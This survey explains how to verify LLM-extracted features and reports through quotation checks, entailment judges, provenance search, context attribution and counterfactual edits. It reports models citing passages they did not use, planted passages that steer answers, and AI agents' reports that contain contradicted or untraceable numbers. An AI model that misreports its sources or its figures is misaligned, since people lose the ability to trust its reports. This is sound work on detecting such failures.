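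*mimeo* (2026), which compiles experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, accepts any quotation under 20 characters without checking that it appears in the source, because short strings are hard to match reliably. "Billed me twice" (15 characters) would therefore pass even if the complaint were only about a late delivery. Requiring an exact match seems better for short strings. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires every quotation to be one unbroken span of at least two words and eight characters, and enforces this with ordinary code so that a model cannot override it.

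### Deciding whether the passage supports the feature

A model can attach a wrong feature to an accurate quotation. Rogic and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the mouse strains used in genomics experiments, and for one experiment it answered "FVB/NJ" when the text mentioned only "FVB". Its quotation contained the correct name, so a curator could spot the mistake at once, but software needs some way to compare the answer with the quotation.

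Researchers call this task *textual entailment*, or natural language inference. A model receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment is looser here than in logic. It usually means that an ordinary reader who accepted the premise would also accept the hypothesis, which is close to the definition of support.

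The passage serves as the premise, and software turns the feature into a hypothesis. Barrow and colleagues join the type and the value, so the scorer compares "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012" with "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" and returns a probability of entailment. For the complaints, the hypothesis might be "The customer reports paying twice for one purchase". The hypothesis should include the analyst's definition of the feature. "I paid £40 in March and £40 in April" doesn't entail the full sentence above, but if the hypothesis were only "double charge", the scorer could easily give that passage a high probability.

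The scorer can be a small classifier trained for entailment, or an LLM judge told to answer "supports" or "insufficient". Barrow and colleagues compared the two on Canadian refugee decisions. Nine language models had extracted dates, places, organisations, judges' names and hearing types from the decisions, and people annotated 1,500 of these predictions. Bad predictions included a hearing marked "Private" based on the words "date(s) of hearing", and an organisation called "iad file no." The table shows how well each scorer detected predictions that their passages didn't support.

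| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small entailment model, no further training | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
| HHEM 2.1, an existing hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| Small model trained on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| Small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels, then 500 human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

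The ready-made entailment model did badly, perhaps because text like "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17" looks nothing like the sentences it was trained on. Training it on about 40,000 labels from GPT-4.1 required no human annotation and brought its score close to GPT-4.1's. Further training on the 500 human labels raised its score above GPT-4.1's, though 200 would have been enough. Annotators produced 250 labels an hour because they only had to read a short passage for each one.

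If the small model did equally well on the complaints, it would catch about 1,030 of the 1,200 wrong flags. That assumes each error is visible in the quoted passage, which is optimistic.

The small model's lower cost matters mainly for large datasets. GPT-4.1 cost about $0.002 per prediction, and the small model cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. Checking 3,000 flags with GPT-4.1 would cost $6, so the saving wouldn't justify training a classifier. Checking the database of 5.5 million facts about plants and animals would cost about $11,000 with GPT-4.1 and $4 with the small model. The small model also learned from labels for a fixed set of features, so an LLM judge is probably better for an exploratory analysis that keeps producing new ones. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a current one might well beat the small classifier on the same test.

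### Real quotations that don't support the label

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, measured how often a quotation exists but doesn't support the label it was given for. They gave three models the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear". In one condition they gave only a label, and in the other they also had to quote the abstract. Software accepted the quotation only if it matched the abstract exactly, apart from spacing. The team ran each condition three times. Each model then judged all three models' answers, including its own, from the label and quotation alone.

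| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Coverage, quotation required | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Runs with a valid quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions judged supported, range over the judges | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |
| Accuracy, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, quotation required | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |

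(*Coverage* is the share of runs that gave a usable label other than "unclear". Accuracy uses the majority of three runs and seems to count an abstention as an error, which would explain GPT-5.2's low figure.)

Between 83.3% and 91.2% of runs had a valid quotation, but the judges considered only 48.0% to 78.8% of the predictions with evidence to be supported. A dashboard that reported "91% of quotations verified" would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it would to someone who read the quotations.

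An unsupported label can still be right. Gemini 3 Flash had the weakest evidence and the most accurate labels, so most of the labels that the judges rejected must have been right. Similarly, a model could correctly flag complaint C-04417 but quote "Please refund one of them". Those words are in the complaint, but a reader who saw only them couldn't tell that anyone had paid twice. The model may have relied on other parts of the text, but testing whether it used the passage it quoted takes a different kind of experiment.

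Whether discarding unsupported answers helps therefore depends on how many errors there are to remove. For Claude Opus 4.5, which made the most errors among the answers it gave, keeping only supported predictions raised the F1 score from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. For Gemini 3 Flash, it removed roughly half the answers and hardly changed the score, from 0.945 to between 0.932 and 0.951.

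Asking for quotations also changed the answers. Coverage fell by 1.5 to 5.5 percentage points, because the models answered "unclear" more often and Gemini 3 Flash produced more output in the wrong format. Accuracy fell significantly only for Claude Opus 4.5. In most of the remaining errors, the models labelled a trial as metastatic only when it admitted both groups of patients. The quotation rule could have caused some of these errors, because it allowed only one continuous quotation and an abstract may well mention the two groups in separate sentences. The reference labels were also stricter than the task, because annotators had consulted the full papers and found that some trials that looked purely metastatic in the abstract admitted both groups. Anyone who adds a quotation requirement to a working pipeline should allow several quotations per feature, and run a sample with and without the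 requirement to see whether the features change.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. They asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and to support every claim with a quotation. Eleven of the models attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims. But according to an LLM judge, the quotations fully supported only 34 to 79% of the claims that had them. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims and full support for 37%.

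When a quotation didn't fully support a claim, it was rarely irrelevant. Usually the claim went slightly further than the quotation. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. When an LLM searched the guideline sections that the model had read, it found the missing evidence for most such claims, and the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were supported rose from 37% to 85%. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped to varying degrees, but some claims still lacked full support in their quotations.

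Claim length was part of the problem. The judge fully accepted 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 words or more. A feature like "reports a double charge" makes one short claim, so it should be accepted more often than these claims were. A feature like "was charged twice and never received a refund" needs evidence for both parts and is easier to check as two features. If a flag fails the support check, the pipeline can search the rest of the complaint for a better passage before rejecting the flag.

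### How support checkers err

All of these support rates depend on the judge, and models differ in how much evidence they require. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) gave several models 565 claims from scientific papers, each with the abstract of a cited paper, and asked whether the abstract supported the claim, contradicted it or contained too little information. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims where the abstract contained too little information.

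On the complaints, a judge as cautious as GPT-5.4 would reject about 600 of the 1,800 correct flags, and one as decisive as Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept about 400 of the 1,200 wrong ones. The real numbers would probably be lower, because a double charge is simpler than a scientific claim. Both models have successors, which may have different biases. But newer models aren't necessarily better balanced, since the most even-handed judge in this test was GPT-4, by far the oldest.

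Sadeghi and colleagues built a system that makes use of this caution. GPT-5.4 reads the abstract first, and if it answers "not enough information", the system fetches passages from the full paper for GPT-4 to judge. The system scored 86.7 (micro-averaged F1) on a small test set of 91 claims, compared with 82.2 for the best model that read only abstracts. For complaints, a cautious judge could read the quoted passage first, and a second judge could read the whole complaint when the passage isn't enough.

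Other studies also found that judges can be too strict or too lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 102 claims and rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. The study's three judges agreed with the annotators on 80 to 95% of claims. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts check citations in long computer-science reports. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts only 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and it was usually more lenient than they were. Zhang and colleagues report much closer agreement between their judge and two human annotators (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), but the annotators had co-written the paper and labelled only 70 cases.

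Judges also seem less reliable when they have to say what is wrong with the evidence. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal questions, sorts claims into four verdicts. It chose the same verdict as law-trained annotators for only 46% of claims, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 88.5%. GANDR and the annotators often agreed that a claim was under-supported but chose different verdicts. A pipeline should probably rely on a judge only to decide whether a claim is "supported" or "not supported".

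To find out whether a particular judge is too lenient or too strict, someone could check 100 of its decisions, ideally 50 acceptances and 50 rejections. At 250 passages an hour, this would take under half an hour. Adding a second judge is no substitute for this check, because it may err in the same direction.

### Evidence outside the quoted passage

A customer writes: "I thought you had taken the payment twice, but the second one was my husband's order." The model wrongly flags the complaint as a double charge and quotes "you had taken the payment twice". Those words are in the complaint and seem to support the flag, so a scorer that reads only them will accept it. Short quotations make this error more likely, and *SafePassage* prompted its model for very short ones, just the item and one or two neighbouring words. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* guards against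 the error with an auditor, a separate model call that has to confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Complaints are short enough for the scorer to read in full, so it should check both whether the passage supports the feature and whether anything else in the complaint contradicts it.

Longer documents leave more room for cherry-picking. A patient may praise the nurses early in an interview and criticise them half an hour later, and a model that has to support "satisfied with the nursing" will find a genuine and relevant quotation. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that pairs every sentence of a generated text with every sentence of its sources. It labels each pair +1 if the source sentence supports the generated one, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it is irrelevant. The generating model doesn't choose the evidence, so it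 can't leave out the sentences that contradict it.

The scorer in this tool is a 395-million-parameter model that reads the text and all its sources in one pass. On the team's benchmark it reached an F1 score of 82.4, about the same as a prompted Qwen model some 600 times its size. When the researchers prevented it from relating source sentences to one another, the score dropped to 66.5, which suggests that whether a sentence supports or contradicts a claim often depends on the sentences around it. Annotators wrote most of the contradictions in the benchmark because the original data contained very few. The tool found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in the test set, while a version that scored each pair of sentences separately found one.

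Chu and colleagues also tested whether people notice contradictions that nobody points out. Thirty participants read generated answers beside their sources and decided which sentences they would cite. The sources both supported and contradicted some sentences, so the right decision was not to cite those as they stood. Participants got 28% of these right with no highlighting, 23% with only supporting evidence highlighted, and 52% with both kinds highlighted. The difference between 28% and 23% could easily be chance, but highlighting only the support clearly didn't help. Human annotators made the highlights, so a real tool, which makes mistakes, would probably help less. Someone who audits a theme by reading the quotations listed under it is in much the same position as the participants who saw only supporting evidence highlighted.

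Some features don't rest on any particular passage. No quotation can show that a customer never asks for a refund, or that an AI agent never ran the tests. *GANDR* lists such claims of absence as a known difficulty for its verdicts. A quotation can refute them, so the pipeline can search for a counterexample instead. For C-04417, "Please refund one of them" disproves "never asks for a refund". If the search finds nothing, that is some evidence for the feature, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Features such as "becomes angrier over the course of the exchange" need several passages in order, and a judge that reads the whole text. A pipeline should let the model mark such features as having no single evidence span, because otherwise the model will supply a quotation anyway and the first check will pass it.

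Like the audit trail, this test starts from the flags, so it can't find missed cases. Barrow and colleagues note that their pipeline improves only precision. It can also lower recall, since every correct flag that the scorer rejects becomes another missed case. If the company deleted every flag that a judge as cautious as GPT-5.4 rejected, it would keep about 1,200 of the 1,800 correct ones, and recall would fall from 90% to 60%.

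## Finding which passages an answer depends on

A quotation can exist and support a feature without affecting the model's answer. Suppose someone gives a model the Wikipedia article on Heath Ledger and asks who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model probably learned this in training, so it can answer from memory, then find a sentence in the article that agrees and cite it. The citation would pass a text search and a support check, but the answer would have been the same without the article.

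*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) examines citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means giving a model documents to answer from. It calls a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* if the answer also depended on the passage. It uses the term *post-rationalization* for citing a passage that supports the answer when the answer did not depend on it.

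The difference matters most when the documents are public. A model that classifies published trials or court decisions may have been trained on text about them, so its findings could come partly from that training rather than from the documents provided. Private complaints wouldn't be in the training data, but the model can still base its answer on the wrong part of one. If each prompt includes the name of the web form used to submit the complaint, the model might flag complaints because they came through the billing form, then quote whatever sentence fits.

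### How often the citation and the cause differ

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether adding a few words to a passage could change which passage a model cites. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, and asked again. In one case, the model had cited the Heath Ledger article when answering a question about the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model cited the episode instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The citation switched to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. So a model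 can cite a passage because its words match the answer, though this model may well have used the Ledger article the first time.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answers more directly. They replaced a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages with a false one throughout the passages, then asked again. A model that reported the new number had used the passages, and one that repeated the old number had answered from memory. Six small models repeated the old number in 1.2 to 15.7% of the cases where the test was conclusive. Four of them cited a passage for at least 89% of these answers, about as often as for answers they had taken from the passages. The passages contained the right number before the edit, so a support check would not have flagged these answers.

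Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so it's unclear what the rate would be for current frontier models.

### The smallest text that gives the same answer

Journalists and researchers in the Police Records Access project are building a statewide database of cases in which police used force. It covers more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists want the names of the officers involved. For one 35-page file, gpt-4o-mini answered "Officer Anderson, Maya" (not the real name). Journalists can't tell from a name alone where to look in the file, so they often read all of it. An engineer wrote a search for words such as "Officer" and "Captain". It made review seven times faster, but it returned many irrelevant passages and missed relevant ones.

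Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, who work with the project, developed a tool called BLIP for this problem and describe it in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They first tried simpler methods on five datasets, using 500 question-document pairs from each. When they asked gpt-4o which sentences its answer came from, the sentences it named were enough to reproduce the answer in 65 to 79% of cases, depending on the dataset. The 10% of the text most similar to the question was enough in 49 to 78% of cases. Newer models may be better at naming their sources, but a user still couldn't tell which of the named passages to trust.

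BLIP therefore tests each candidate passage. Let *T* be the text, *Q* the question and *L*(*T*, *Q*) the model's answer. A subset *P* of the sentences in *T* is a *verifiable provenance* if *L*(*P*, *Q*), the same model's answer when given only *P*, is equivalent to *L*(*T*, *Q*). The whole text always qualifies, so the subset also has to be small. A provenance is *minimal* if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer.

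Take this invented complaint, which a model has flagged as reporting a double charge:

1. I have been a customer for years.
2. On 3 May I ordered a kettle.
3. My bank statement shows a £40 payment to you that afternoon.
4. It shows a second £40 payment an hour later.
5. I placed only one order.
6. Nobody has answered my emails.

Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever its input includes both sentence 4 and sentence 5, and "no" otherwise. Each sentence can be included or left out, so testing every subset of six sentences would take 2⁶ = 64 calls. In general, *n* sentences need 2ⁿ calls, which is a 211-digit number for a file with 700 sentences.

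It is much cheaper to remove one sentence at a time and leave it out if the answer stays the same:

| Call | Sentences the model sees | Answer | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | drop 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no | keep 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | no | keep 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | yes | drop 3 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 5 | yes | drop 2 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | yes | drop 1 |
| 7 | 4 | no | keep 5 |
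| 8 | 5 | no | keep 4 |

Calls 7 and 8 are a second pass over the remaining sentences. Nothing changes, so the search stops, leaving sentences 4 and 5. The search works backwards because successive prompts then begin with the same text, and providers charge less for text they have just processed.

A long document still needs at least one call per sentence. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, this method took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP reduces the cost by searching in two phases. It divides the text into blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model gives the same answer again. Then it removes sentences from the blocks it added.

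With blocks of two sentences, BLIP might rank 3–4 first, 5–6 second and 1–2 last. The model answers "no" from sentences 3 and 4 alone and "yes" from sentences 3 to 6, so BLIP discards sentences 1 and 2 without testing them individually. Removal then takes four calls and the second pass takes two. The total is again eight calls, so pruning doesn't help with a complaint this short. But if a document has 300 sentences in 20 blocks and the top two blocks are enough, two calls eliminate 270 sentences. When many sentences remain, BLIP also removes them in batches of one, two, four and so on, and goes back to one when the answer changes.

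With gpt-4o-mini, the recommended version of BLIP cut the text to 3 to 11% of its length, depending on the dataset. The search cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds. If a police file shrank as much as the longer documents in these tests, a journalist would have to read one or two pages instead of 35. The search isn't worth running on the complaints, because 3,000 searches of eight calls each would take 24,000 calls to shorten texts that someone can read in a few seconds.

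### Why extra text can change the answer

Removing one sentence at a time works best if extra text doesn't spoil an answer. Lin and colleagues call a task *strongly monotonic* if a verifiable provenance always stays verifiable when any other sentences from the document are added to it. Real text sometimes breaks this rule, as in this complaint: "You charged me twice. I assumed the second payment was my husband's order. He says he ordered nothing." If asked whether the customer was wrongly charged, a model would probably answer "yes" given the first sentence, "no" given the first two, and "yes" given all three.

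The search can still succeed if it makes more than one pass. On the first pass, it can't drop the third sentence, because the second would then mislead the model, but it can drop the second. On the next pass it can drop the third, leaving "You charged me twice." This is why BLIP makes repeated passes. The task is *weakly monotonic*, meaning that you can rebuild the full text from any verifiable provenance by adding one sentence at a time, in some order, without losing the answer.

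If a task isn't weakly monotonic, the search can stop with more sentences than the answer needs. Suppose the model also answered "no" when given only the first and third sentences, perhaps because it couldn't tell who "he" was. Removing any one sentence from the full text would then change the answer, so the three sentences together would count as minimal even though the first is enough. Weak monotonicity rules this out. On three datasets, 96 to 100% of tasks were weakly monotonic and 81 to 98% were strongly monotonic, depending on the model and dataset.

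### Wrong answers come back too

BLIP's passages reproduce the answer in 100% of cases, but only because BLIP rejects any that don't. Two sets of questions about tables provide better evidence, because the rows needed for each answer were known. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96 to 100% of questions, while gpt-4o named them for 62 to 79%.

A passage that reproduces the model's answer shows what the answer depends on, but the answer may still be wrong. If the model mistakes the £40 subscription for a double charge, it will probably do so again when it sees only that sentence. Shortening the text can also remove the evidence against a flag. Suppose a customer writes, "You seem to have charged me twice. Sorry, the second payment was my husband's order," and the model wrongly flags the complaint. The first sentence alone reproduces the flag, so BLIP would drop the second. A reviewer should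 therefore see the passage in its context, as a support checker should.

An answer can also have several minimal provenances, like the two witnesses for BayTours. If the kettle complaint had a seventh sentence, "In short, you charged me twice," either sentence 7 or sentences 4 and 5 would be enough. When Lin and colleagues asked for a paper's publication year, one passage that reproduced the answer was a reference to a different paper. BLIP can search for several passages, and looking for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question.

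For some answers, the smallest passage that reproduces the answer doesn't show what the answer depends on. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone reproduces it. Similarly, a model would probably answer "no" to an empty complaint, so BLIP can't explain why the model didn't flag the 200 missed cases.

The result is also specific to one model, so another model or a person may need different sentences. Eight people who tried BLIP rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for retrieved text. But one passage from a police report only listed "John Smith" (name changed) as the involved and reporting officer, which left readers unsure whether he had used force.

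Free-text answers add another source of error, because a language model has to judge whether two answers are equivalent. Five models got 90 to 97% of such judgements right on 2,000 test pairs. One wrong judgement can cause the search to remove a sentence that the answer depends on. Yes-or-no features avoid the problem, since software can compare the answers exactly.

### Scoring passages by removing them

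*Context attribution* gives every passage a score for its influence on the output. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, compare several ways to calculate it:

- Scoring each passage alone measures how likely the model is to produce the output from that passage and nothing else.
- *Leave-one-out* measures how much the output's probability falls when one passage is missing.
- The *Shapley value* comes from game theory. It adds the passages one by one, records how much each raises the probability, and averages this over all possible orders.

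The kettle complaint shows how they differ. We count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and leave out sentences 1, 2, 3 and 6, which always score 0.

| Method | Six sentences: 4, 5 | With the seventh: 4, 5, 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each sentence alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

Scoring each sentence on its own fails when the answer depends on two sentences together, and leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time, fails when the text repeats the same information. The Shapley value handles both cases by averaging a sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences can be added. For n sentences, the number of orders grows even faster than 2ⁿ, so in practice software samples a few of them.

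TracLLM makes fewer model calls by scoring passages in groups. It keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until single passages remain. It also combines all three scores. Wang and colleagues tested it on documents of about 11,000 words. They planted passages in the documents that pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards a wrong answer, then checked which methods found those passages.

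| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

In one test, scoring each passage alone did as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time, because any one of the planted passages could produce the wrong answer. In another test, with GPT-4o-mini, two planted passages produced the wrong answer only together. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. It makes sense to score passages alone first, remove the ones this finds, and run TracLLM only if the answer doesn't change.

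All these scores are hard to interpret when the model already knows the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some documents and then ran four attribution methods, including TracLLM. Scores from the three methods that rely on output probabilities fell after training, since the model can still draw on its memory of a passage when the passage is removed. None of the four did much better than chance at distinguishing passages the model had trained on from new ones. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says.

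Attributing 3,000 answers at 404 seconds each would take two weeks. Attribution is more useful for investigating one surprising claim from a prompt that held hundreds of summaries, such as a report's statement that a third of double charges followed a failed payment. Most of these methods also need output probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, although TracLLM can compare the wording of outputs instead.

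### Changing the text to see whether the answer follows

A *counterfactual test* changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes too. Changing the kettle customer's "I placed only one order" to "I placed two orders" should remove the flag. Unlike BLIP, this test has a known right answer, because whoever edits the text decides what it says.

Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, applied the idea to 250 published cancer trials. Three models classified each trial by whether it had met its main goal. They received the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. In two further conditions, the abstract reported the opposite result, with or without the original DOI. The table shows the models' accuracy, counting the reversed result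 as correct in the last two rows.

| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed abstract and original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Always answering "met" would score 58%. The models scored much higher from titles alone, partly because some titles give the result and perhaps also because the models remembered some trials. The title and abstract scores alone can't rule out that the models relied heavily on memory. The reversed abstracts make that unlikely, since the models nearly always answered according to the edited text. But the edits reversed explicit statements in the results and conclusions, and models might follow a subtler change less reliably.

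An edit should be plausible and change every mention of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory. Qwen2.5-14B repeated the old date in 8.5% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, and in 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away. It also helps to include edits that shouldn't affect the answer, such as turning the kettle into a toaster. If the model changes its answer after such an edit, it is reacting to something other than the relevant facts.

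An analyst could edit 100 flagged complaints in about a day, at five minutes each, and rerun the model on them at almost no cost. She could also swap the name of the web form to see whether the model relies on it. The results describe the pipeline as a whole rather than any single flag, so she only needs to repeat the test when someone changes the prompt or the model.

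## Checking numbers and summary claims

A report on the complaints can be wrong even if every flag in it is right, because its findings are about thousands of complaints. A count depends on which complaints the query selected. A percentage also depends on the *denominator*, the total the count is divided by. "Most" is a claim about a percentage, and "none" is a claim about every complaint, including those without a flag.

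### A wrong percentage with sound quotations

Suppose reviewers have removed the 1,200 wrong flags from the complaints data, leaving 1,800 correct flags, each with a supporting quotation. The company received 5,000 complaints in each half of the year, and each half has 900 of the flags. In July another team took over delivery complaints, so the analyst's script stopped including them in the total. The company received 1,400 delivery complaints after July, and none reported a double charge.

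| | January–June | July–December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags | 900 | 900 |
| Complaints received | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Complaints in the script's total | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| Share in the report | 18% | 25% |

According to the report, double charges rose from 18% of complaints to 25%, but nothing changed. Someone could read all 1,800 quotations without noticing the error, because it is in the unflagged complaints. The analyst could reasonably include or exclude delivery complaints, but she has to do the same in both halves.

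The error guide in *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, lists "wrong metric population" and the wrong unit of analysis, such as reporting a count of complaints as a count of customers. A separate category covers steps that are reasonable in themselves but rely on an earlier wrong result, such as charting the 18% and 25%.

Some of these errors are visible in the report itself. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong et al., 2026) reproduces a memo that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote about the retailer Home Depot. The memo lists quarterly net sales as $39.7 billion but sales of building materials alone as $52.8 billion, presumably because the second figure covers the full year. A program that checks whether any part exceeds its total would catch this error.

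### Splitting a report into claims

The check starts by splitting the report into claims that can each be true or false separately. "Double charges rose to 30% of complaints, mostly because of failed payments" contains three: the share, the rise and the cause. The type of claim then determines the check:

| Claim in the report | Type | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 complaints report a double charge | Count | Rerun the query and count distinct complaint identifiers |
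| That is 30% of complaints | Percentage | Recompute the count and the total separately |
| Double charges were more common than late deliveries | Comparison | Recount both over the same complaints |
| Most double charges followed a failed payment | "Most" | Replace the word with a number: 1,050 of 3,000 is 35%, so the claim is false |
| Nobody threatened legal action | Absence | Search for a counterexample |
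| Customers found the apology insincere | Interpretation | Link to the complaints it summarises and read a sample |

Code should do all the counting. In *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models 470 questions about sets of 10 to 1,000 tweets. The models were best at deciding whether any tweet had a given property, worse at comparisons, and worst at counts and calculations, especially with more than 500 tweets. These were mostly small models that had to answer without reasoning first, so the best current ones would probably do better. But in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), on questions that require combining information from across a long text, GPT-5 scored 59% when given the whole text, and a coding agent using the same model scored 72%. A model should therefore classify each complaint separately, and a query should count the stored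 answers.

Recomputing a number involves checking that it matches the query's result and that the query answers the right question. *DataSTORM* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports from databases, includes a manual audit of 50 numerical claims. The number matched the result of the cited query for 86% of them, and the query answered the right question for 94%. The 25% in the complaints example would pass the first check, since the script did return it, but fail the second. A percentage is easier to check if the query always outputs the count, the total and the number of exclusions with it.

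Numbers can also change between the query and the final text. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the model attach a record identifier to each number it writes. The software that displays the text then compares each number with its record and marks it as verified only if they match. An unmarked number may still be correct, because the model may have left out the identifier.

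One of Solatorio's matching rules rounds both the displayed and stored values before comparing them. If the stored value for economic growth is 5.7% and the rule rounds to whole numbers, a displayed 6% passes, but so does 6.4%. It would be safer to round only the stored value, to as many decimal places as the text shows.

Code can't recompute an interpretation, but it can retrieve the complaints behind it. In *SLIDERS* (2026), a system for answering questions from many documents, a model has to write a query that returns the rows used for its answer. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by linking each claim about a computed value to the variable that holds it, and each broader conclusion to the claims it rests on. The software rejects links to variables that don't exist, but it can't check whether a claim describes the value correctly. A model could still describe the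 count of flagged complaints as "customers who paid twice", so a person has to review the descriptions. For an interpretation, the reviewer should also read some complaints outside the linked rows, since a model can easily find ten customers who thought an apology was insincere.

All this applies to the features as the model recorded them. The query for double charges will return 3,000 every time, although the true number is 2,000. Correcting the count requires trusted labels.

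### Few wrong claims, many wrong reports

Luo and colleagues applied this kind of procedure to 1,440 investment memos, which four AI agents wrote from the official filings of 30 companies. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims and chose a check for each type. For example, it recalculated changes and compared current values with stored official figures. The filings contradicted only 1.2 to 1.8% of each agent's claims. But 37 to 41% of each agent's memos contained one or more contradicted claims, and a reader couldn't tell which claims those were.

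If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a report contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Codex's memos had 63 claims on average, of which 1.77% were contradicted, so the formula predicts that 68% of the memos would have at least one contradicted claim. Only 37% did, because the errors were clustered, with an average of three in each memo that had any. The formula therefore predicts poorly, but it does show why an error rate per claim can't be used as an error rate per report.

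People reviewed 200 of the claims that the program marked as contradicted and agreed with it on 188. The claims it marked as verified are less certain, because the paper has blank placeholders where the results of their audit should be.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching a folder of result files for each number in a report works badly on scientific papers written by AI agents. This search is the obvious test when a checker has only the finished report and the result files.

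*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built with scientists from US national laboratories. Nine agents each received 15 published or recent papers. For each paper, the agent ran experiments on a follow-up question and wrote up the results, for a total of 135 submissions. The instructions required every number to be traceable to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and only 21 passed its integrity check. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and it wrote 11 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

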